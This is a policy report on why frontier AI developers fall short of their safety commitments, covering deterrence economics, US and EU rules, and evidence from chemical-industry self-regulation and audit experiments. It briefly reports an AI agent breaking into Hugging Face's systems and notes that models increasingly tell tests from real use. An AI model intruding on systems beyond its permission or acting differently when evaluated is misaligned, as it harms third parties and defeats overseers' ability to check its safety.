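# Weak external enforcement as an explanation for frontier AI safety gaps

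## What is the enforcement explanation for gaps in frontier AI safety?

The enforcement explanation is that frontier AI developers fall short of their safety promises because, until recently, almost nobody outside the companies had the power to make them keep those promises. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, most of them have promised to test their models for the ability to cause severe harm, and to protect or hold back any model that has it. Outsiders often cannot confirm that the companies do this work, and in some cases have concluded that they do not.

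California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, defines "frontier developer" more narrowly. The law's thresholds are 10²⁶ computing operations in training and $500 million in annual revenue, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

### Frameworks, system cards and gaps

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and sets out what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. They share much the same structure, which *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes as a set of capability thresholds, a commitment to evaluate whether a model has crossed one, and a consequence if it has. OpenAI's framework is typical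 and has two tiers, summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). If a model is rated "High", meaning it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, OpenAI must add safeguards and security controls. If a model is rated "Critical", meaning it could open new routes, OpenAI undertakes to halt further development until its protections meet a stricter standard.

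The first frontier AI safety policies appeared in September 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, four more joined later, and twelve have published theirs.

A system card, or model card, is the report on a single model's testing and risks that a developer publishes when it releases the model. It records how the developer applied the standing commitments in its framework to that model. Anyone checking whether the developer kept those commitments has to compare the two documents and look for what is missing.

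A safety gap is the difference between what a developer does about severe risks and what it has promised to do, or what independent experts regard as a minimum. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes a case that her watchdog group, the Midas Project, took up in February 2026. Google had updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework promises fresh evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", so the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, whose evaluations therefore applied, and later added that Google had run further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google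 released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had already been running on a new model. Google may well have run every test it promised, but people outside the company had only the spokesperson's word for it.

A company that has promised nothing can still have a safety gap if its practices fall below a minimum set by experts. CSIS cites a 2025 finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers, that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

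### The causal claim

The enforcement explanation is that developers underinvest in safety because no outside body can require the work, check it and punish its absence. Gallagher says more bluntly that the companies "aren't following their own rules — and no one is making them." The California legislature wrote a milder version into SB 53. In a passage reproduced in the compliance dataset *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), the legislature acknowledges that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but finds that not all of them report in a way that is "consistent and sufficient" and concludes that reporting has to be mandatory.

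Simple algebra shows what the claim assumes. Consider a piece of safety work, such as a month of extra testing before a release. Let *c* be its cost to the developer, including the delay. Let *b* be the developer's own gain from avoiding embarrassment and earning the trust of cautious customers, and let *h* be the expected harm to everybody else that the testing prevents. Society benefits on balance if *b* + *h* > *c*, but a developer that counts only its own gains does the work if *b* > *c*. Such a developer therefore skips worthwhile work when *b* < *c* < *b* + *h*.

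Enforcement adds an expected penalty, *pF*, to the developer's side of this sum, where *p* is the probability that somebody detects and punishes a breach and *F* is the size of the punishment. The developer now does the work if *b* + *pF* > *c*. The enforcement explanation is that much of the safety gap lies in the middle band, and that *pF* has been close to zero for most of the time since 2023.

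Developers may still do safety work without external enforcement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an otherwise critical review of AI governance, credits the leading laboratories with investing more in safety infrastructure than any law required. The sum allows for that, since *b* can be large, and larger still at a company whose staff care about *h* for its own sake. But the company itself weighs *b* and decides whether to stop the work. The same review finds that the laboratories revise their commitments unilaterally.

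The expected penalty was also never exactly zero, because ordinary law applies to AI companies. OpenAI faces a class action over a July 2026 incident in which one of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But such lawsuits follow harm, so they seldom reach a company that skips a promised test if no harm results.

### Duty, verification and sanction

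"Enforcement" covers a duty, a way to verify compliance, and a sanction for breaches, and a regime can have some of these without the others. Without a duty, there is no breach to detect. Without verification, the probability of detection (*p*) is zero, and without a sanction, the penalty (*F*) is zero. Deterrence depends on the product of *p* and *F*, so a huge fine that can never be imposed deters no better than a diligent inspector who has no power to penalise. Governments have nonetheless tried most combinations that lack one or more of the three.

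The United States has promised verification without the other two. In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it had no enforcement mechanism. In December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models itself before release, under agreements with five developers, but it too depends on their consent. Such arrangements can still have some effect, because a damaging audit that becomes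 public reduces trust in the company, which in the terms above raises *b* for doing the work properly. The accord's effect will therefore depend a good deal on whether anyone outside the companies can read the auditors' findings.

For a year, the European Union could not enforce the obligations its AI Act placed on providers of general-purpose models. The obligations took effect in August 2025, but *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that until 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those providers, could only talk to them informally. It could not compel a company to hand over documents, order an evaluation of a model, or impose a fine. The Hugging Face intrusion happened in the last days of this period. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*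 quotes an association of small European technology firms that called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence".

EU law now imposes duties on AI developers and penalties for breaching them, but its weak point is now verifying compliance. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the evaluation unit as the new powers took effect. Christoph cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. California's SB 53 has a similar imbalance, because it carries fines but leaves outside audits optional and requires developers only to disclose whether they used them. Illinois has since approved SB 315, which makes third-party evaluation compulsory.

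### A ladder of bindingness

Duties also differ in how tightly they hold a company. The table runs from the loosest arrangement to the tightest.

| Rung | Example | Who can act if the company falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Private policy | In-house testing, such as the further tests Google described for Deep Think | The company's own managers |
| Public pledge | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Critics, customers and staff, by protest or departure |
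| Pledge to a government | The commitments that companies made at Seoul in 2024 | The same people, and governments by complaint |
| Disclosure law | The EU duty to publish a summary of the content used in training | A regulator, if the document is missing or inadequate |
| Law that holds a company to its own framework | California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general, if conduct departs from the framework |
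| Law that sets a substantive standard | The EU duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks | A regulator, if the safety work itself is inadequate |
| Licensing | OpenAI's proposal of 2023, which neither California nor the EU adopted | A regulator, by refusing permission in advance |

The first three rungs are voluntary commitments, so no authority can penalise a company merely for breaking one. A company can also withdraw a commitment without anyone's permission, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the core promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. The obligations from the disclosure law upward are binding, and a company can withdraw from one only by getting the law changed or leaving the market.

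A law that holds a company to its own framework is unusual in that the state enforces rules the company wrote. Gallagher attributes this to politics, because lawmakers could pass a bill only by working with the industry's existing practice. CSIS found the same pattern across US states, where the most demanding proposals failed and those that mirrored what companies already did became law. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher quotes as the opposing voice, defends the approach on its merits. He argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so a law that leaves the content open is arguably better. The EU AI Act goes further but meets the same difficulty. It states the duty to manage systemic risk in broad terms and leaves the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which signatories use to show that they comply.

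A more demanding legal requirement does not guarantee strong enforcement. In the year to August 2026, the EU had a substantive standard in law but no means of punishing a breach. A modest disclosure duty, backed by regular inspections and fines that were sure to follow a breach, might have changed conduct more.

### What the explanation predicts

If weak enforcement causes the gaps, compliance should improve once a duty becomes enforceable. Europe offers a fairly clean test because the duty took effect in August 2025 and the powers to inspect and fine followed in August 2026, with the duty unchanged. If compliance improved only after the later date, that would suggest the sanctions were the cause. An earlier improvement would be harder to interpret, since companies might have been respecting the legal duty itself or anticipating the fines.

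If weak enforcement explains the gaps, companies that a law covers should also do better on safety than companies it leaves out. Simply comparing the two groups would be misleading, because the thresholds in these laws select the largest and richest developers, which can afford bigger safety teams with or without the law. A better test is how much the difference between the groups changes when the law takes effect.

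If weak enforcement explains the gaps, a company should put less effort into whatever stays voluntary. A developer under SB 53, for example, should publish its framework on time and report incidents when required, but be less diligent about the outside audits that the law leaves to its discretion. This comparison is the most informative one because it holds the company, its rivals and its technical skill constant. Its flaw is that legislators tend to leave voluntary the tasks that nobody yet knows how to specify, which are also the hardest to do well.

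Laws that require a company to keep its own commitments complicate all of these tests. The easiest way to comply is to promise less, and a developer that does so will have a better compliance record without doing any more safety work. A fair test has to measure how much safety work a developer does as well as whether it keeps its commitments.

Safety gaps also have other possible explanations. Competition between companies may be the deeper cause. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Some of the problems may be technically unsolved. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes reliable results hard to get no matter who demands them. A company may also not know that it is falling short, because specialisation keeps each part of the organisation from seeing the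 organisation's combined deviations. Zhu calls this structural secrecy, borrowing from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged it "too early to assess in detail" how the new laws would affect risk management or actual risks. SB 53 had then been in effect for a month, and the EU could not impose fines for another six. They also noted that there were few outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because little information is public and no standardised external audits exist. Researchers comparing conduct before and after a law must therefore rely largely on what the companies choose to publish. The enforcement explanation counts this reliance among the causes of the gaps.

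## When do penalties change what companies do?

The claim that companies keep safety promises only when breaking them costs more than keeping them comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Gary Becker proposed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds that of using the same time and resources another way. On this view, offenders have the same motives as everybody else but face different costs and benefits. Becker meant the theory to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery. Economists have since applied it to factories that pollute, and much of the evidence on how companies respond to penalties comes from that work.

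### The condition for compliance

Let *G* be what a company gains from a breach. For skipped safety work, *G* is *c* − *b* in the earlier notation. With *p* and *F* as before, a company that considers only money complies when *pF* ≥ *G*.

Becker worked with utility instead of money, so a company's attitude to risk affects the result. If a company is neutral about risk, halving the chance of punishment while doubling the fine changes nothing. A company that dislikes risk responds more to a 10% rise in the fine than to a 10% rise in the chance of paying it, and a company that enjoys risk does the reverse. Becker cited studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of punishment, but those offenders were individuals. A large company can probably judge a $1 million fine by its expected cost alone, but it is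 less likely to judge a penalty that threatens its survival that way.

In this model, if offenders are risk-neutral, a government's cheapest policy is to catch almost none of them and punish those few very heavily, because inspectors and courts cost money while a fine only moves it from one party to another. However, Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. Companies also have finite assets, and most statutes cap the fine. With *F* limited, deterrence fails if *p* falls below *G*/*F*.

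Becker also distinguished two aims a government might have. One is to stop every breach, which requires near-certain detection and a penalty larger than the gain. The other is to make the punishment match the damage, which means setting the penalty equal to the harm done to others. In the earlier notation, when *pF* equals *h* the developer does the work if *b* + *h* > *c*. This is also society's test, so the developer does exactly the safety work worth doing. The second policy is more attractive in theory, but it requires an estimate of *h*. Legislators who cannot estimate it fall back on flat sums or percentages of turnover, neither of which has any particular relation to the harm.

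### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has annual turnover of $30 billion and a new model that will earn $1 billion a year. One more week of safety testing would delay the release, and a week's earnings are about $19 million ($1 billion ÷ 52). This example assumes that the company gets no benefit of its own from the testing, so *G* is the full $19 million.

California's SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Even if detection were certain, one violation at the maximum would leave the company $18 million better off for skipping the week. The state would have to prove about 20 separate violations, each at the maximum, to remove the gain. With an even chance of punishment, it would need about 39. The EU AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of turnover, which is $900 million for this company. A fine of that size deters if *p* exceeds $19 million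 ÷ $900 million, or about 2%.

| Penalty | Chance of punishment needed to deter skipping one week ($19 million) | Chance needed for four weeks ($77 million) |
|---|---|---|
| One violation at $1 million | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |
| Twenty violations at $1 million each | 96% | No chance is high enough |
| 3% of turnover, $900 million | 2.1% | 8.5% |
| A tenth of that, $90 million | 21% | 85% |

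The last row matters because $900 million is the maximum fine, and a regulator may well settle for less. Even a 2% chance of punishment is harder to reach than it looks, since several things have to happen before a company pays. Suppose outsiders have a 30% chance of noticing the breach, the regulator has a 30% chance of pursuing it once noticed, and the fine has a 30% chance of surviving an appeal. The combined probability is 2.7%, which is only just enough to deter the company if the fine is the full $900 million. A fine that scales with turnover is much weaker against a small company. If the developer's whole turnover were the $1 billion from this model, a 3% fine would be $30 million, and the chance of punishment needed to deter it would rise to 64%.

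The estimate of *G* is rough. The true cost of the delay may be well under $19 million, because some customers would buy a week later and revenue is not profit. It may be far more if a rival releases first and keeps the customers. In either case, the single $1 million penalty would be too small to deter the company unless the delay cost almost nothing.

### Costs other than the fine

Regulators can also order a company to do things, and orders can cost far more than fines. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*, enforcement by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in fiscal year 2011 obliged companies to invest about $19 billion in pollution controls and pay $168 million in fines. The comparison somewhat overstates the punishment, because companies should presumably have spent part of the $19 billion anyway. Still, an order can strengthen deterrence by taking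 away the benefit of a breach. If a company loses that benefit, *G*, when caught and also pays a fine, *F*, it complies when *p*(*F* + *G*) ≥ *G*. In the example, a $1 million fine would then deter if the chance of detection, *p*, were 95%, whereas the fine alone would not deter even if detection were certain.

A court can make a factory install a filter late, but it cannot easily take back the week's head start a company gains by releasing a model early. Ordering the company to withdraw the model would offset more of that gain. Keeping the hypothetical model off the market for ten weeks would cost the company about $190 million, enough to deter the one-week breach if the chance of punishment were 10%. An injunction before release would prevent the gain altogether. Civil liability works more slowly and usually requires an injured party.

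Investors and customers also penalize companies. *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack, 2007), a review for the EPA, describes research linking poor environmental performance to lower asset values, and falls in share price to lower toxic releases afterwards. Another study in the review found better compliance with waste rules where local markets were more competitive, perhaps because customers who cared could go elsewhere. Staff can apply similar pressure by leaving. Companies may also behave well to head off new laws. Shimshack discusses a theory that firms accept some costs now so that voters never demand stricter rules, but judges the evidence for it suggestive rather than definitive.

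Some people also obey the law out of habit. Becker allowed for this with a variable that included "law-abidingness", which education might raise. Shimshack reported a survey of 421 marinas and boatyards in the western United States in which operators' attitudes to government shaped both their fear of regulators and their sense of a duty to comply. Knowledge of the rules matters too. Danish livestock farmers who knew the rules well had compliance levels 28% higher than those who did not, although the farmers who cared most may also have made more effort to learn them. In *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, Shimshack later drew on tax and workplace safety research as well, and concluded that enforcement deters violations but that deterrence "cannot fully explain all patterns of environmental behavior".

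A legal duty with a small fine may therefore change conduct more than the worked example implies. But the same could be true of a promise with no fine, since investors and customers can also respond to a promise, and managers may feel bound by conscience to keep it. More than a decade of experience in the American chemical industry provides a test of this.

### Responsible Care

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and over the 1980s the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities but let each firm set its own targets. For example, the pollution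 code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. Members assessed their own progress each year, no outsider had to check it, and for at least the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Frontier safety frameworks are similar in that each developer writes its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them.

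The programme has become a standard test of promises without penalties because its members' pollution is on public record. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used the emissions reports that US factories file with the EPA, covering 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for more than a pound of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. They then tested whether members improved faster than non-members.

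Members did not improve faster than non-members. In the simpler models they improved more slowly, by a statistically significant margin. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a method that here relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. They therefore urged caution about any claim that the programme did harm, but considered the lack of a benefit fairly well established. Firms with higher emissions than their peers had also been more likely to be members. King and Lenox had predicted this, reasoning that a dirty company gains most from the cover that membership provides.

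The whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after 1990, but mainly among non-members, and King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have drawn public attention to them. But members may have reported emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were, and King and Lenox's models explained only a small part of the variation in improvement.

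Later research with better methods found a worse effect on pollution than earlier work had, but also found that membership reduced accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables to account for firms choosing whether to join. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, at a time when pollution across the sample was falling by 4% a year. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66 per 100 plants.

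So a code with no penalties seems to have failed on pollution and helped with accidents, probably because companies bear more of the harm from accidents. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so *b* in the deterrence sum is large and the firm wants to learn how to prevent one. Most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. King and Lenox had noted that an industry body can spread good practices that also benefit the firms adopting them. For AI developers, this suggests that voluntary commitments should work best on failures that embarrass or damage the developer, such as the theft of its model weights, and worst on dangers that mainly affect people outside the company.

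The chemical industry's shared reputation gave members a further reason to act together. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one firm's accident did to other chemical firms grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members also received fewer planned government inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. A voluntary programme can thus lower *p* for its members, weakening existing enforcement even when nobody enforces the programme's own commitments.

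In 2005 Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory, adding the outside check that King and Lenox had found missing. Two studies compared members with non-members before and after the change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant average effect on accidents. Accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest improvement, but that explanation is less convincing for emissions. An outside check evidently does not guarantee better conduct, and an experiment in western India suggests what else is needed.

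### Who pays the auditor

The state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues persuaded the state regulator to let them change this arrangement for two years at a randomly chosen half of 473 plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

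The researchers changed the audits of those plants in four ways. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

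Under the old system, the audits were close to worthless. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the sample, would have cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors evidently skipped the measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particulates, an air pollutant, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings in ordinary audits falsely showed compliance.

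The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same audit firms working under both systems at once, so it did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Those plants risked the harshest penalties, because the regulator reserved them for readings far above the limit.

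This did not require any new penalties. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cited about a quarter of the plants for a violation and cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them at least once. Honest audits made such penalties more likely to reach the plants in breach, so in the model's terms *p* rose for those plants while *F* stayed the same. This is strong evidence that verification can change conduct where sanctions already exist, and it may explain why certification did so little for a chemical industry code whose sponsor rarely punished anybody. However, the trial cannot show which of the four changes produced the effect, because every plant in the treatment group received all four. Duflo and colleagues thought the changes depended on one another. For instance, higher fees without repeat measurements would still have let plants buy a favourable report on the side.

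### More inspections, little more compliance

Hiring more inspectors may not be enough to raise *p*. In a second trial in Gujarat, which ran alongside the first, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate for a group of plants, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

They favour the explanation that random inspections were poorly targeted. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. It reserved costly penalties for extreme polluters, and random visits mostly reached other plants. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary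 one. Simulations in the final version suggested that visits chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Even so, Duflo and colleagues thought the regulator had poor information on pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

The chance of an inspection is therefore a bad measure of *p*. Companies are deterred by the chance that an inspection finds a serious breach and leads to a penalty. A small regulator with a good idea of where to look may deter more than a larger one that spreads its inspections evenly.

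Research in the United States, where enforcement is more settled, supports the basic model. *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviewed the evidence, mainly on the EPA and state agencies. It consistently found that enforcement against a company reduces both its later violations and those at other facilities, and that it also lowers emissions. The effect on other facilities matters a great deal for a regulator that can bring only a few cases. Shimshack's earlier review reported that enforcement may cut pollution substantially even in industries where compliance is already high, so some companies do more than the minimum when they see a regulator at work. It also found signs that the effect on other firms is limited and fades with time, so a regulator that wins one famous case and then brings no more should not expect the effect to last.

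### What carries over to frontier AI

Of these lessons, the one about auditors applies most directly to AI companies. The companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire their own auditors, the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. An AI audit firm has more reputation to lose than a testing laboratory selling cheap certificates, and Duflo and colleagues warned that their findings may not apply to other sectors. But the incentive to please the client is the same, and a government could remedy it by assigning the auditors, paying them from a common fund and having a second team repeat part of their work.

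King later wrote about the chemical industry in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He argued that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. King and Lenox contrasted the chemical industry with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body set up by American nuclear plant operators. They followed the account of the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute could pass its assessments to the commission, and in one case the commission ordered a plant to shut down.

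Nuclear operators were also few, as frontier developers are, which should make enforcement easier. A regulator watching perhaps half a dozen companies does not have to choose among thousands of plants, as Gujarat's regulator did, and every developer would hear of a fine against any other. A small group also finds it easier to agree on rules and notice who breaks them. But regulation kept economic competition among nuclear operators low, while AI developers compete hard over release dates. The small number of companies also makes the effects of enforcement difficult to measure. King and Lenox had thousands of facilities to compare and Duflo and colleagues had hundreds, but a study of six developers could hardly separate the effect of a law from the peculiarities of each company.

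A more serious difference is that there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Gujarat limits suspended particulates to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second engineer with the same equipment can check the reading ten days later. With AI, two competent teams may test the same system in different ways and disagree. King and Lenox noted that their study was possible only because the chemical industry was among the most closely measured in a country with elaborate reporting rules. An AI regulator can still check simpler facts, such as whether a developer ran the tests it listed and whether it released the model before they finished. Enforcement would then improve developers' record on those points first, and perhaps only on those.

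The losses that most worry AI safety researchers are also rare and extreme, which weakens any penalty imposed only after harm occurs. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the week of testing lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in 100,000. The testing then prevents $100 million of expected harm for a delay that costs $19 million, so society should want it done. But a court can't take more from the developer than the developer is worth. If that is $500 billion, the testing saves the company only $5 million in expected damages, and a company that weighs only money will skip it. Penalties for such risks therefore have to apply whenever a developer skips the precaution, whether or not anything goes wrong. Because disasters are rare, a developer that has never had one may also have been lucky rather than careful. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure partly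 because so few occur that they reveal little about how well a firm is run.

Finally, AI changes much faster than a textile factory. Auditors in Gujarat could return three times a year to measure the same pollutants at the same outlets against the same limits. A frontier developer may replace its leading model within months, so a rule that names particular tests can be out of date before anybody enforces it. A fine that follows two years of litigation may concern a product the company has already retired, and the company will have had the use of the money it earned from the breach in the meantime. An order that delays a release avoids this problem because it takes effect before the company has earned anything.

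## How well have developers kept safety promises that nobody could enforce?

Frontier developers gave governments two sets of safety promises in 2023 and 2024, and neither included a penalty for breaking them. Seven companies made the first set at the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

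The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) contains eight promises. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack new models to find dangerous weaknesses (red-teaming), with special attention to biological and cyber risks and to a model's ability to copy itself. They would share information about risks with each other and with governments, and protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a model. They would reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on each significant new model that included its safety tests. In two broader promises, they committed to research AI's risks to society and to build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

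Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept the White House commitments. The companies intended to follow them until regulation covered the same issues, and the White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The wording also left room to dispute whether a company had complied. In the July version, promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released, and the promise to publish reports set no deadline.

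The second set of promises came from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen organisations, this time including xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Each organisation would define thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable, clearly enough for somebody to assess whether a model had crossed them. If a company could not bring the risk below its threshold, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", which could cost it more than any other promise in either document. But companies could change their approach over time if they publicly explained why, and the document gave nobody the power to decide whether a change went too far.

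### Scoring the White House commitments

The most thorough check of the first set covers all 16 signatories. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their wording. The commitment on model weights, for instance, became three indicators: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using evidence up to 31 December 2024. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments, such as the promise of "empowering trust and safety teams".

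The average score was 52%, or 53.3% in the paper's detailed results. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, satisfying 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

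A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence from the company itself. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so a company may have kept a promise and still scored zero. This is most likely with model weights, because a detailed account of the defences would help a thief. The 17% score may be low largely because companies did not publish what they had done, so it does not refute the chemical industry's lesson that voluntary promises work best where a failure hurts the company itself.

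The second-worst result was on rewards for outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34% and eight companies scored zero. These low scores are less likely to be explained by companies not disclosing what they do, because a company that offers a bounty needs to advertise it to attract reports.

Other scores fit the idea that companies do what is profitable. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which is also good marketing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every risk on the White House's list, and only they had agreements to share non-public information with the US government. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated content, is inflated because companies that made no sound or images passed automatically, but the eight that did make them averaged 84%.

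The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. The two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group already did. A promise to guard model weights, for example, has little relevance to a company that largely does not develop models. The gap was even larger between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, which averaged 74%, and the other ten companies, which averaged 41%.

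If the first signatories were already doing much of what they promised, their scores reveal little about the effect of the promises. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023 and, unlike King and Lenox in their study of chemical firms, no comparison group of companies that never signed. Their average shows how closely companies' published conduct matched the commitments, but not whether the commitments changed that conduct.

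Companies can also score well while doing weak work. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman judged that most companies technically met most commitments, but often poorly. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bounty programmes that excluded jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could replicate themselves, a danger the commitments specifically mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

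The same article recounts a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI still has the best score in the later study, which gave credit for documented steps without trying to measure how well a company carried them out.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers promised the British government that they would open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access.

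### Late and missing documents in 2025

The promise to publish a report on each major model is the easiest for outsiders to check, because anyone can see whether the report exists. In 2025 three leading developers released models without a report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a model card about three weeks later, after explaining that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a model card. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that xAI's own framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results.

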